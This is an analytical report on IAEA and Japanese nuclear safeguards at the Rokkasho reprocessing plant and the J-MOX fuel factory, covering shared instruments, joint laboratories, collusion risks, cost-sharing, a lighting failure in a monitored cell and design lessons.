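The Nuclear Regulation Authority explains that staff of the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) analyse samples in the joint laboratory, either together or separately, and that each side then evaluates the results independently. Two evaluations of the same measurement can expose a calculation error or a hasty judgement, but not a faulty measurement, because both start from the same number. Ehinger and Johnson therefore also require procedures for tracking every sample and for controlling the laboratory's measuring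 systems and software.

The IAEA prepares the plant's sampling plan and so chooses what to sample. If JNFL or NMCC prepared it, they could avoid any tank whose contents did not match the accounting records. The sampling network's advance schedule weakens this protection.

These conditions would be hardest to meet if the joint laboratory had to close while the plant was running. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* explains that the plant produces too many samples to ship elsewhere, so JNFL agreed with the IAEA and JSGO that safeguards analysis would in that case take place in JNFL's own laboratory. The company under inspection would then own the building and probably the instruments. The IAEA could still choose the samples, escort them and watch the analysis. It could also mix in samples whose composition only it knew, to check whether the instruments gave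 correct results for material that JNFL could not recognise. Without such a test, it would be hard to call the results independent.

### What Japan concludes for itself

Japanese inspectors accompany the IAEA and also gather evidence for their own government. According to the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC)'s *In-field Verification Activities*, they check accounting records, count and identify items, and take samples for NMCC to analyze. At plants other than Rokkasho, State inspectors send their samples to NMCC's laboratory at Tokai. NMCC evaluates material unaccounted for and also calculates statistics on operators' measurement errors and on the difference between the amount a reactor shipped and the amount the reprocessing plant received. It reports these statistics to JSGO.

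The government uses this work to reach an annual finding. For 2025, the Nuclear Regulation Authority concluded that licensees had "properly accounted for and controlled" all nuclear material in Japan. Inspectors from the Authority and NMCC spent 1,954 person-days on national inspections that year. The Authority's *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (13 May 2026) also reports that 2,177 licensees and other users filed 4,958 accounting reports.

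This finding concerns the conduct of companies, laboratories and other users. It cannot settle whether the government itself has diverted anything, because the government makes the finding. Japan gives its inspection results to the IAEA, which is to verify them under their agreement, partly through measurements "conducted by the Agency".

### Comparing three laboratories

The IAEA, the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) and the operators also compare their measurement results. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the purpose is to identify and improve operators' measurement capabilities. The NMCC's *International Cooperation* lists a "three-comparison" of chemical analyses among its joint work with the IAEA.

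With two laboratories, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A third makes it possible to estimate each laboratory's error separately. If the errors are independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the difference between two laboratories is the sum of their individual variances, so:

JNFL's variance = (JNFL–NMCC variance + JNFL–IAEA variance − NMCC–IAEA variance) / 2

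Suppose that over many samples the differences between JNFL and each inspectorate have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, and those between the two inspectorates 0.2 per cent. JNFL's variance is then (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.23, and its standard deviation 0.48 per cent. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.14 per cent for each inspectorate, so JNFL's laboratory would be the one to improve.

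The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be in a joint laboratory. Suppose the IAEA and NMCC had used the same instrument, and it had added a common error of 0.3 per cent to both their results. This error would cancel when their results were compared, so both would still seem accurate to 0.14 per cent. The formula would instead attribute the error to JNFL, giving it a figure of 0.48 per cent when the true one was 0.37. Detecting the fault would require samples of known composition, because comparing the three sets of results could not reveal it.

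*Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes several reviews of JNFL's laboratory that the company, the IAEA and the State system had carried out jointly since 2012. Reviewers checked whether JNFL had kept its earlier promises, examined its quality procedures on paper and in demonstrations, and looked at its results, including those from exercises with other laboratories. They also compared its methods with the International Target Values, the uncertainties that a competent laboratory should be able to achieve, and the reviews led to a series of recommendations. Staff of the organisations involved wrote the account, and its summary does not give JNFL's scores, so it is better evidence of the procedure than of the laboratory's quality.

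JNFL can learn from these comparisons how accurate the inspectors usually are, and therefore roughly where their alarm limits lie. This does little harm, because the target values already give a fair idea. But JNFL must not learn the inspectors' error on a particular canister or tank before declaring its contents.

### The conclusion that the world sees

The IAEA publishes its own conclusion every year for each country as a whole. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority summarised the conclusions for 2025 in June 2026. Of 138 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, 75, including Japan, received the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, the IAEA was still assessing whether there were undeclared materials or activities. It could draw no conclusion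 about material at some facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025 because it had been unable to verify that material. So the IAEA does withhold conclusions, at least when it has lost access altogether.

Baldwin, in *Technical Implementation of Nuclear Nonproliferation Cooperation to Complement IAEA Safeguards*, explains that the IAEA withholds the information supporting its conclusions from the public as "Safeguards Confidential". The information could contain trade secrets or details of a plant's physical security, and governments might be less forthcoming if they expected it to appear in the press. The annual report goes first to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which authorises the release of part of it. An outsider therefore cannot check how much the conclusion for Japan depends on Rokkasho's shared instruments, or whether any of them has produced a discrepancy.

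Baldwin points out that the IAEA must keep the information it receives confidential, but the country that supplied it need not. Japan could publish its own data from Rokkasho, subject to JNFL's commercial interests. He also warns that separate channels of information could lead to inconsistent messages. If JSGO found a problem at Rokkasho that the IAEA had missed, or the reverse, their conclusions would conflict. The two sides can raise such problems at regular meetings, the highest of which is an annual Joint Committee, but the IAEA would still have to reach its own conclusion.

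In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2026) called Japan a "model state" and named the joint laboratory among the most notable examples of its cooperation. This is a government's view of its own record. It shows that Japan values the laboratory, which is some reason to expect continued cooperation, but it is not evidence that the IAEA could detect deception there.

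### If the State helps the operator

The most serious objection to sharing instruments is that Japan's inspectors know them and could pass that knowledge to JNFL. Ehinger and Johnson treat guarding against such cooperation as a design requirement. They say safeguards must give assurance that the State cannot work with the operator to defeat the IAEA's measures or its "investigations into possible discrepancies".

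At Rokkasho, NMCC processes JNFL's accounting reports and also shares instruments, cameras and seals with the IAEA, so one organisation handles both the declaration and the equipment used to check it. JSGO and NMCC meet the IAEA every day at the plant, and for some checks the IAEA notifies JNFL through the State inspector. JNFL also provided an expert to work with the IAEA's safeguards team in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson praise this arrangement for improving communication. It probably did, but it also placed someone from the inspected company among the people designing the inspections.

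None of this is evidence of collusion, and collusion would require people in at least two organisations to keep a serious secret. A government can put a great deal of pressure on people to do so, however, and the IAEA's protections have to work without relying on their honesty. They work better against some kinds of knowledge than others:

| What the State could pass to JNFL | Main protection | Does it answer the objection? |
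|---|---|---|
| How an instrument works | Secret keys inside sealed housings | Yes, for forged data |
| Readings before the declaration | Encryption and delayed access | Yes, if only the IAEA can unlock them |
| Flaws in the software | Outside testing; IAEA control of patches | Reduces it |
| What a sensor fails to notice | Overlapping instruments; inspectors on site | Reduces it |
| When equipment is down | Restricted status reports; remeasurement | Reduces it |
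| What the inspectors will check next | Random choice at short notice | Reduces it |
| What the IAEA suspects | Collecting evidence before asking questions | Reduces it |

Knowledge of the design is the easiest risk to guard against, because the private keys and the recorded marks on each housing protect the IAEA even against someone who has the blueprints. Shared seals are more vulnerable, because Japanese staff who can check a seal may also know which marks a forger would have to reproduce. The IAEA can protect itself by keeping some identifying marks secret, or by using its own seals where a break-in would matter most.

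Delayed access also answers the objection, as long as the technology enforces the delay. If JSGO cannot decrypt the readings until the declaration has arrived, it has nothing to pass on before then. The IAEA therefore does not have to rely on a promise not to look at the readings or share them, made by the party it is supposed to check.

Physical weaknesses are harder to protect. Someone who knows that a neutron counter is less sensitive near the floor can plan around it. Overlapping instruments make this harder, but if the State shares those too, JNFL could learn the weaknesses of all of them. Knowledgeable inspectors walking through the plant are harder to plan for, because no manual lists what they will notice.

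Random selection helps only while the choice stays secret. If an inspector announces a choice and the measurement begins ten minutes later, JNFL has little time to act on it. For samples that go through the network, a tip from the State would add little to what JNFL already knew from the schedule. In an investigation, the IAEA reveals what it has noticed when it asks its first question, and the State could then help JNFL prepare an explanation. The IAEA would do better to secure the records and samples it needs before asking, but it cannot investigate for long without the State's cooperation.

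Japan is also reconsidering the roles of the government and NMCC, which a panel has been discussing since October 2025. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's goals include more capacity and closer cooperation with NMCC. It told operators in April 2026 that it had added four inspector posts in fiscal 2025 and three in fiscal 2026, ahead of the extra work expected at Rokkasho. Separating the staff who process JNFL's declarations from those who see the inspection data would reduce the risk of a leak within NMCC, but not the risk that the government decides to cheat.

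After the experience at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson advise that the operator, the State and the IAEA each have separate measuring systems wherever possible. The State would then no longer handle the IAEA's readings, and would know much less about faults and triggers. Separate systems would not deal with weaknesses in the plant itself, such as a false pressure in a dip tube that all three parties' gauges read.

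## Who pays, and whether sharing saves money

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL divided the cost of safeguards at Rokkasho. Other governments helped through support programmes, under which they give the IAEA money, equipment, research or staff on top of their ordinary dues. Ehinger and Johnson confirm this division but give no sums or percentages, and no total for the plant appears to be public.

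The more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems have been described as a large financial burden. Writing the requirements, installing the equipment and testing it also took a lot of staff time. In its final stage, the IAEA's Rokkasho project had a team of around 35, including some cost-free experts, specialists who work for the IAEA at someone else's expense.

### What each party contributed

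JNFL's contributions are the easiest to identify. It owns the sampling network and the ordinary pressure gauges on 80 vessels, and it took on replacing ageing parts in PIMS, the glovebox system. It also built a scale model of the extraction columns and another of the plutonium evaporator. Solution moves continuously through the columns and evaporator, so JNFL needed a way to calculate how much plutonium they held at any moment. The company also paid for cutting the sheaths out of the input tank.

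The Japanese government paid for a large part of the LASCAR forum. It modified JNFL's sampling network with the IAEA, and the two run the joint laboratory together. Ehinger and Johnson warn that building and operating such a laboratory can be expensive and that the parties should agree on their roles early, but they do not explain how Japan and the IAEA divided the cost.

The support programmes paid for much of the development work. The IAEA's *R&D Programme 2008–2009* lists 13 support tasks for Rokkasho, five from the European Commission, four from the United States, two from Japan and one each from France and Britain. The Commission's tasks included a laser scanner that records the layout of pipes and cells, so that inspectors can later check for changes. The American tasks included software for reviewing inspection data, and one of the Japanese tasks covered equipment for the MOX store.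 The IAEA reported that support programmes had backed all the research and development for the plant, but the agency still had to pay its project staff and inspectors, and pay for its share of the installed systems.

Japan contributes through its own inspections and its support programme. In April 2026 the programme's tasks included the Rokkasho laboratory and the J-MOX safeguards systems, which it has supported since 2008, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center. The programme also covered training for inspectors at Rokkasho and several cost-free experts.

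### The sums that are public

Published budgets cover all of Japan, the whole IAEA or J-MOX alone. The science ministry, then in charge of safeguards, had a safeguards budget of 2.57 billion yen in fiscal 2006 and requested 2.85 billion for fiscal 2007. The Nuclear Regulation Authority budgeted 3.39 billion yen for fiscal 2021, slightly less than the 3.44 billion in fiscal 2020. This money pays for inspections and data processing at every nuclear site in the country.

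Reprocessing sites took about 43 per cent of inspection days in 2022. If costs were proportional to inspection days, these sites would account for about 1.45 billion yen of the fiscal 2021 budget. This is only a rough guide, because it includes the closed plant at Tokai and leaves out the extra cost of the Rokkasho laboratory.

The United States contributed $105 million to the IAEA's regular budget in 2022 and $31 million in cash and in kind through its support programme, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Another 22 countries and the European Commission also have support programmes. The dollar figures cover the IAEA's work worldwide.

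The IAEA's 2025 budget helps explain why the agency depends on partners for equipment. The regular budget provided €435.8 million for operations but only €6.3 million for capital spending, with another €24.3 million of capital needs unfunded. Late payments by member states had also left the agency short of cash in 2023. Instruments that a partner has already bought are therefore attractive, even if protecting them is expensive.

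### Whether JNFL paid the most

For future plants, Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the State and the IAEA share the financial and staffing burden, "with the operator carrying the largest burden". They do not report that JNFL paid the largest share at Rokkasho.

Who paid the most depends partly on what counts as a safeguards cost. JNFL needs gauges to run its tanks, and it would need a sampling network even without inspections. JNFL may well have paid the most if the accounts include this equipment, along with the scale models, the design changes and the calibration of hundreds of vessels, but the governments probably paid more if the accounts include only what the parties bought for inspectors.

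JNFL's accounts are unlikely to settle the question. A separate body, the Nuclear Reprocessing Organization of Japan, sets the fee that the company charges for reprocessing. *Rokkasho Redux*, a commentary from the regional nuclear policy network APLN, criticises the fee-setting process as opaque and says no third party has independently analysed JNFL's rising cost estimates for building and operating the plant.

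The evidence is better for J-MOX, and it suggests that the State pays. In its spending review for fiscal 2022, the Nuclear Regulation Authority argued that national funds should pay for the J-MOX safeguards equipment in its programme, because Japan's agreement with the IAEA makes the State primarily responsible. The Authority spent 79 million yen on this equipment in fiscal 2021. JNFL received 52 million, mostly for designing the stands that will hold the instruments and calculating whether they would survive an earthquake, and passed 46 million of that to Fuji Electric and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The remaining 27 million went to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which tested instruments and paid others to do so, including Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

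The State paid the operator as a contractor for this work. JNFL also has its own safeguards systems at J-MOX, which the Authority's figures do not cover. The IAEA received JNFL's preliminary design in June 2005, but in its 2008–2009 programme it still planned to "consolidate" the cost shares of the State, the operator and the agency. The parties have since divided ownership and maintenance of the equipment, but they have not published the percentages.

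### Where the expected saving went

LASCAR accepted shared systems as a way to save money and space, but Ehinger and Johnson report that using them "proved to be a difficult and expensive endeavor". The main reason was that authentication was added late to most of the systems, which they think early consultation and proper vulnerability testing would have avoided.

Sharing saves money only if the extra protection a shared instrument needs costs less than a second instrument, and adding that protection late can turn the saving into a loss. As an invented example, suppose a second instrument costs 50 million yen to buy and install. If engineers design the protection into the first instrument for 20 million, sharing saves 30 million. If they add it to a finished system for 70 million, sharing costs 20 million more than buying the second instrument.

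By this reasoning, sharing makes most sense for expensive instruments such as PIMS. The industrial gauges on the less important vessels are probably cheaper, so the shortage of space is a stronger reason to share them than cost.

In this example, the IAEA could reasonably prefer sharing even though it costs 20 million more overall. If JNFL owns the instrument and the Japanese government pays the 70 million for protection, the IAEA avoids spending 50 million on its own instrument.

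The parties abandoned sharing in one case, JNFL's Waste Drum Assay System, because authenticating it would have cost too much and the inspectors had a cheap alternative in their portable gamma-ray detector. The detector takes about 15 minutes per drum, was expected to detect less than 1 gram of plutonium, and does not depend on JNFL's isotopic data.

The drums suited this approach because inspectors can measure them again and because they contain little plutonium compared with a significant quantity. But the portable detector uses more inspector time, since someone has to be there for every measurement.

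Some of the other overspending had little to do with sharing. Work on the Integrated Inspector Information System, the software that collects and evaluates the inspectors' data, started much too late. JNFL's declarations then needed a new format and a new method of transmission, which Ehinger and Johnson describe as costly. The cameras were meant to reduce the number of inspectors on site, but reviewing the pictures still takes a lot of inspector time, even with better software.

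Rokkasho's location also raised the cost. Ehinger and Johnson think a plant within easy reach of Vienna could have relied more on inspectors and less on expensive unattended systems. The savings from sharing therefore have to be judged against the cost of the unusually large number of instruments the plant needed.

### Whether separate instruments would have been cheaper

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it "might have been more practical and less expensive" for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, because authentication would have cost less. They add that the physical constraints of a plant will always force the parties to share some systems. They also advise future projects to consider joint use to share costs and reduce the number of systems.

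These views are compatible if sharing is the exception and each shared instrument has to be justified. But the verdict on cost is informed judgement without figures, and it is based on comparing separate instruments with shared ones that mostly had to be modified after installation. This is good evidence that sharing is expensive when protection is added late, but much weaker evidence about systems designed for sharing from the start. JNFL's expectation that signal splitting and early design would cut costs is also unsupported by published figures.

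Even if using its own instruments had been cheaper overall, the IAEA would have had to pay more of the cost, and it already struggles to fund its equipment. Instruments owned by the IAEA also need seals and protected cables, so ownership reduces the cost of authentication but does not eliminate it.

J-MOX should be a fairer test, because the parties planned to share instruments there from the start. They are also standardising components and data software across the owners' systems to make installation and maintenance cheaper. The results so far are mixed. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes JNFL's planned system for measuring material left in the gloveboxes, which Los Alamos is developing under contract to JNFL. In 2024, nearly 20 years after the project began, the IAEA was still working out how to split and authenticate the system's signals. It had asked the US support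 programme for help from Los Alamos in finding a cheaper method that would leave the IAEA in control of authentication. Early planning does not guarantee a cheap solution, though settling the question before installation should cost less than changing the system afterwards.

### The cost of delay at J-MOX

The IAEA based its original cost estimate for J-MOX on a start in 2012. Construction began in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and did not fully restart until September 2022. The IAEA then had to redo its spending and staffing plans and allow for ten years of inflation. Chew and colleagues, who work for the IAEA, JSGO and JNFL, give neither the old estimate nor the new one. If prices had risen by 2 per cent a year, equipment priced in 2012 would have cost about 27 per cent more by 2024.

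In August 2024 JNFL delayed completion again, from the first half of that fiscal year to fiscal 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Further Delay to Japanese Reprocessing and Mox Plants* (2024). Chew and colleagues had warned that any delay would keep the IAEA's extra project staff in place longer and require more money.

The Japanese government's spending on J-MOX safeguards equipment has followed the construction work:

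| Fiscal year | Budget (million yen) | Spent (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35 | 28 |
| 2019 | 32 | 29 |
| 2020 | 73 | 37 |
| 2021 | 87 | 79 |
| 2022 | 371 | Not reported in the 2022 review |

The Nuclear Regulation Authority spent only half its budget in fiscal 2020 because JNFL changed its schedule, which delayed some of the work. By the end of fiscal 2021 it had installed no instruments. The 371 million yen for fiscal 2022 was more than twice what it had spent in the previous four years. The Authority expected the average cost of each design or stand to rise from about 6 million yen to 26 million, presumably because it was moving from drawings to manufacture.

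According to an earlier review by the Authority, the programme began in fiscal 2001 and J-MOX was due to open in 2016. One of the programme's instruments, the Improved Plutonium Canister Assay System (IPCA), will measure containers of MOX powder. A review sheet published by the Ministry of the Environment shows that the main body of the IPCA was complete by fiscal 2011, when the programme's budget was about 135 million yen. In 2024 the IPCA was still being tested at Los Alamos. If J-MOX opens in fiscal 2027, the main body will be at least 15 years old when it first measures plutonium there.

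According to Chew and colleagues, stored equipment may age and its software may become outdated before J-MOX starts up. The parties would then have to pay to maintain, upgrade or replace it before installation. JNFL has to provide suitable storage because the IAEA cannot install anything until the Nuclear Regulation Authority finishes its safety reviews.

Cameras are a smaller risk, since the IAEA can send them to other plants and buy new ones later. Instruments built around J-MOX's containers and gloveboxes would be much harder to use elsewhere. It would be cheaper to finish their design and authentication early but delay manufacture until JNFL has a credible opening date.

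## Disputes over trust and control, and the changes made for J-MOX

People who worked on safeguards at Rokkasho have described frustration over who controls shared equipment and over some requirements that arrived late. They do not mention a formal dispute between Japan and the IAEA. The same parties had a chance to do things differently at J-MOX, the fuel factory beside the plant.

### "Why don't you trust us?"

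According to Tolk and Zendel, the limits on opening equipment and seeing data often frustrate the IAEA's partners, who ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel were describing joint use in general and named no partner, so their account is not evidence that anyone at JSGO or JNFL asked the question.

They answer that, in many cases, the trust the partner wants would allow it to alter the equipment or the data. For example, a JNFL technician might ask to replace a failed circuit board in a sealed cabinet without waiting for an inspector. He probably only wants to get the gauge working again, but he could also fit a board that outputs false values, and an inspector who arrived later could not detect the change from the readings. The IAEA's conclusion would then depend on the honesty of the company it was checking.

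Inspectors cannot make an exception for a partner they know well. Tolk and Zendel say that trusting a partner that much would require a directive from the IAEA's Director General. Without one, IAEA staff must treat the partner as a potential adversary. This may help relations at the plant, because an inspector who refuses a request is following a rule, not accusing anyone. The rule also lets the IAEA treat Japan the same as a country with a worse record.

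The answer is less convincing for data, since a partner that can only read a signal cannot change it. The IAEA's main reason for withholding readings no longer applies once the operator has made its declaration. Yet Tolk and Zendel say the IAEA might never share some data. This can be justified, because a long series of past readings would show the operator how large the instrument's errors usually are. But a partner could reasonably expect the IAEA to explain why it was permanently withholding a particular set of data.

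### Contracts, late requirements and sampling

Ehinger and Johnson do not blame only one side for the clash at Rokkasho between JNFL's fixed contracts and the IAEA's late requirements. They think the IAEA's uncertainty was partly to be expected, since nobody had designed safeguards for such a large plant before. They also note that the IAEA's multinational staff changes continually, which makes continuity hard to maintain over a long project. JNFL therefore had to negotiate for years with changing counterparts while its contractors needed settled drawings. They acknowledge that inspectors' requirements can be a heavy burden on an operator, which may have to modify the process, install equipment, adjust tests and calibrations, and disrupt its schedule.

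Work on the inspectors' data software started late, which forced JNFL to change its declarations. Johnson and Ehinger write that the operator, the State and the IAEA all found it "a costly and frustrating experience" to design data systems when the plant was almost finished. Each needed its own system, but the three systems also had to exchange data. Johnson and Ehinger therefore want declarations to include operating schedules and the source of each figure as well as the quantities of material. If an operator has built its system to report only quantities, adding this information later can mean changing the databases and testing them again. Some of it may also be commercially sensitive, so the parties need to agree early on who may see it.

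The sampling network was a more lasting problem. At each monthly check, the accounts close at a set time, and the IAEA would ideally sample all the tanks at that moment. JNFL did extensive planning and simulation tests for this stocktaking, but Ehinger and Johnson report that the network was still too inflexible for the IAEA's needs.

Suppose, for illustration, that solution containing 2 grams of plutonium per litre flows from one tank to another at 1 cubic metre an hour. If inspectors sample and measure the second tank three hours after the first, 6 kilograms of plutonium will have moved in between, and they could count it twice. They can correct for this if they trust the record of the flow, but then their check depends on the tank gauges as well as the samples.

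The parties reduced the problem by choosing a cutoff time when most of the material is in tanks that inspectors can measure. This makes the accounts more accurate but the check easier to predict. The IAEA's extra checks, about every ten days, only partly make up for that predictability.

### When the lights went out

A more recent failure involved equipment that belongs to JNFL but that inspectors depend on. In a presentation to the Nuclear Regulation Authority on 21 December 2023, JNFL explained how all the lights had gone out in a shielded cell that inspectors monitor:

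1. Bulbs on one lighting circuit failed. The maintenance section considered only nuclear safety when it decided how urgent the repair was, and postponed it.
2. Another section planned to cut the power to the second circuit for maintenance, and told the section responsible for safeguards.
3. The safeguards section did not check whether the first circuit was working, either when it learned of the plan or when the work took place.

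The safeguards section had asked staff to confirm on their rounds that the cell was not completely dark. A cell with one working circuit passed this test, so the failed bulbs went unreported.

The inspectors lost their view without anyone needing to break a seal or alter data. A sealed camera in a dark cell would keep producing correctly signed pictures that showed almost nothing. The IAEA's rules for shared instruments mainly cover the instrument, its cables and its software, but this failure was in the lamps and the maintenance schedule. An operator could deliberately blind the inspectors the same way and call it a mistake, although nothing in JNFL's account suggests that it did so.

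JNFL admitted that poor coordination between its safety, security and safeguards work had caused several incidents. It found that staff in its safety sections did not understand the safeguards requirements, that responsibilities were unclear and that it had too few people for the work. These admissions are more persuasive than the company's favourable accounts of its own cooperation, because it had no reason to exaggerate them.

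The regulator was not satisfied with JNFL's initial analysis. At a meeting on 30 November 2023, it told the company to analyse in more depth what had gone wrong and what it had to do. It also pointed out that the IAEA, not JNFL, carries out safeguards, and asked JNFL to explain how its own staff dealt with the agency. JNFL planned to resubmit its report on the incident.

By 14 December JNFL had changed its internal rules so that its safeguards section sets standards for JNFL's own equipment that inspectors need. JNFL said the section would also approve plans for work that might affect safeguards. The company proposed adding a clause to the plant's safety regulations prohibiting safety work from interfering with safeguards or security.

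### The case JNFL and Japan make

JNFL's own papers contain much less about friction. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, by JNFL and Orano, presents signal splitting, along with early attention to the inspectors' requirements, as a way to give inspectors the information they need at lower cost. The cost argument for splitting is good for a gauge that JNFL has to install and maintain anyway, but weaker where inspectors could install their own gauge outside the cell. It also does not address JNFL's control over the power, lighting and sensors before the split.

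JNFL also started work on safeguards earlier for J-MOX. According to Shimizu and Ikegame's *Experiences and Challenges of Safeguards By Design for J-MOX*, the company began its own studies in the 1990s to learn how the inspectors' equipment would affect the factory's layout, ventilation, electricity supply and process control. Official meetings with the IAEA began in 2005, when JNFL applied for its licence, and most of the inspectors' equipment was specified in them. An operator that has reserved space and power in advance should have fewer contracts to renegotiate, though it still has to guess some of what the inspectors will ask for.

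Shimizu and Ikegame, who both worked at JNFL, say that Japan's stricter safety rules of December 2013 then disrupted this plan. Meeting the rules required changes that affected the design of some safeguards equipment. According to JNFL's 2023 presentation, designers at the fuel factory gave priority to equipment that needed safety approval, which affected the safeguards equipment there. The regulator asked JNFL to take safeguards requirements into account in the schedule for the factory's design approvals. JNFL's planning in the 1990s had not prevented a conflict because the new safety rules did not yet exist.

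JNFL also wants inspections to interrupt production as little as possible. Sampei, Shimizu and colleagues (2014), in *Current Status of J-MOX Safeguards Design and Future Prospects*, say that the IAEA's approach should suit the factory's features. They describe a plan to verify all the material moving through the factory, with frequent declarations from JNFL and inspections at random times. They expected unattended equipment to make inspections more credible and more efficient. Production can also continue while the instruments measure.

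The most favourable account comes from Johnson and colleagues, who include staff from JNFL, the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC). They call Rokkasho a successful example of collaboration and say that the parties could not have reached an agreed conclusion without it. Shirley Johnson also co-wrote the reports that describe the frictions, so the favourable and critical accounts do not come from opposing camps. The parties could have worked well together and still built an expensive system. But a paper they wrote jointly is unlikely to describe their worst disagreements.

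### Share early, or keep systems separate?

Ehinger and Johnson recommend considering joint use, which seems to conflict with their recommendation to keep systems separate wherever possible. They word the call for separate systems more strongly and explicitly base it on the experience of joint use at Rokkasho.

Full separation, with each party using its own instruments, would have required 40 instruments instead of the 18 on the 2009 list: two each of the 12 that two parties share, three each of the five that all three share, and the one that only the IAEA uses. JNFL would also have had to send every canister of finished powder through two measuring stations, one for each inspectorate.

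Whether the recommendations can be reconciled depends on what "possible" means. If it means only physically possible, the parties should never share an instrument to save money, and the first recommendation has little use. If it also means affordable, they have to weigh cost against independence for each instrument, and Ehinger and Johnson do not say how. Their conclusion suggests the stricter meaning, because the only reason it gives for unavoidable sharing is lack of room in a plant.

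A workable compromise would be to start with separate instruments and share one only if two conditions are met. First, there is no room for a second sensor, or protecting the shared one costs clearly less than buying another. Second, an instrument that the partner does not control can reveal a serious false reading.

The detectors on the powder gloveboxes pass these tests reasonably well, since they are hard to duplicate and inspectors can check them against SMMS-1 and the canister measurement system, iPCAS. The 12 most important tanks need less shared equipment, because inspectors can attach their own gauges to JNFL's tubes. iPCAS is the hardest case. Inspectors use it to check other instruments, so there is less to check it against, but the IAEA shares it with Japan. If the IAEA could afford only one more instrument of its own, a canister measurement system would be a good choice.

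The compromise leaves some risk, because an instrument that reveals large errors may miss small ones. But it explains why both recommendations can be sensible. Early consultation is useful even if the parties decide not to share, because separate instruments also need space, cables and power.

### What the parties changed for J-MOX

J-MOX will handle up to 130 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year, and machines will do all the fuel fabrication. Chew and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, which will send data to a central server. Software will then track the material in near real time.

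The IAEA first drafted its approach to J-MOX in 2006, three years before Ehinger and Johnson recommended separate systems. The current plan still relies on extensive joint use. The parties have therefore followed the advice to consult early much more closely than the advice to use separate systems.

The J-MOX Joint Technical Committee, which dates from early 2006, brings together the IAEA, JSGO, NMCC and JNFL. It reviews the requirements, conceptual design, test plan, test results and maintenance plan for each shared instrument or piece of software. Work cannot move to the next stage of development, manufacture or acceptance until the committee approves. At Rokkasho, a similar review could have revealed early on that the inspectors' software needed a different declaration format.

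The committee meets only twice a year, so a rejected design could in principle wait six months for another review. In 2023 the parties added video meetings every two weeks, which should help them settle problems sooner. JNFL uses these meetings to give 3D virtual tours of the factory, so the parties can agree on where instruments will go before the rooms are built.

The committee also gives JNFL and JSGO detailed knowledge of how the shared instruments perform, which could help someone find physical weaknesses in them. The IAEA keeps some decisions to itself. Its internal groups review the overall safeguards approach, and a project board under the Deputy Director General for safeguards oversees the work.

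Each instrument has a single owner, either the IAEA, JSGO or JNFL, which maintains it and hires its own contractors. This makes it clearer who has to repair a fault, though the IAEA must still take part in every step for a shared instrument, including maintenance. The Japanese government has developed some of the instruments that the IAEA will use to check Japan. *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System* (Nagatani, Kawasue and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of two of them with real MOX at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's factories.

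| System | What it measures | Developed by | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Fuel Assembly System (AFAS) | Finished fuel assemblies, including the length that contains fuel | Nuclear Regulation Authority, with Los Alamos | Met IAEA requirements in tests by 2014; under test again or still in 2024 |
| Advanced Verification for Inventory Sample System (AVIS) | Samples of MOX from the stock | Nuclear Regulation Authority, with Los Alamos | Met IAEA requirements in tests by 2014 |
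| Improved Plutonium Canister Assay System (IPCA) | Containers of MOX powder | Nuclear Regulation Authority programme | Under test at Los Alamos in 2024 |
| Glove Box Unattended Assay and Monitoring system (GUAM) | Material left in gloveboxes | JNFL, with Los Alamos | Signal splitting still unsettled in 2024 |

These tests show that AFAS and AVIS measure well enough, but a separate vulnerability assessment is needed to determine whether either would withstand tampering.

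The owners use the same standard parts and software, which provides some of the savings of joint use without making two parties depend on the same sensor. But one software flaw could affect all three owners' instruments, so comparing the instruments might not expose it.

A Japanese expert who previously worked on J-MOX at JNFL also helps the IAEA. Since January 2024 he has reviewed drawings and technical documents for the agency and helped the two sides understand each other. His role raises the same concern as the earlier JNFL expert's role in Vienna.

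The IAEA's requirements are still not final, even after these changes. In 2024 it was still revising its 2006 approach to match its newer plan for Japan as a whole, and was negotiating the detailed inspection procedures with JSGO and NMCC. JNFL could reasonably complain, as it could have at Rokkasho, that it has to design the factory before it knows exactly how the inspections will work.

### GUAM, the unresolved case

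GUAM is JNFL's own system, but the IAEA wants to use its signals. GUAM measures holdup, the powder that stays in the gloveboxes after processing. JNFL needs this figure for its accounts, and the inspectors need it because an operator could overstate holdup to hide a theft. Overstating the plutonium in each of 100 gloveboxes by 80 grams could hide the theft of 8 kilograms, one significant quantity.

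The IAEA has to decide where to copy the signals and how to protect them up to that point. If GUAM had the same layout as PIMS, the glovebox system at the reprocessing plant, the IAEA could copy the data in three places:

- **At the detectors.** The inspectors would receive the signals before JNFL's electronics could change them, but the IAEA would need to protect 142 connections.
- **At the hubs.** There would be only 30 places to copy the data, but the cables from the detectors and the hubs themselves would need protection.
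- **At the computer.** One connection would be enough, but the inspectors would receive figures that JNFL's equipment had already processed. A signature added there would not show whether the figures were right.

The IAEA wants a cheaper method that leaves it in control of authentication, so it probably cannot copy the data only at the computer. A middle option with fewer protected points and regular tests using a sealed radioactive source looks more attractive.

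The IAEA has asked Los Alamos for help. Los Alamos is developing GUAM, so it is well placed to suggest where to split the signals. A different organisation should carry out the vulnerability assessment, because Los Alamos would be looking for faults in its own work.

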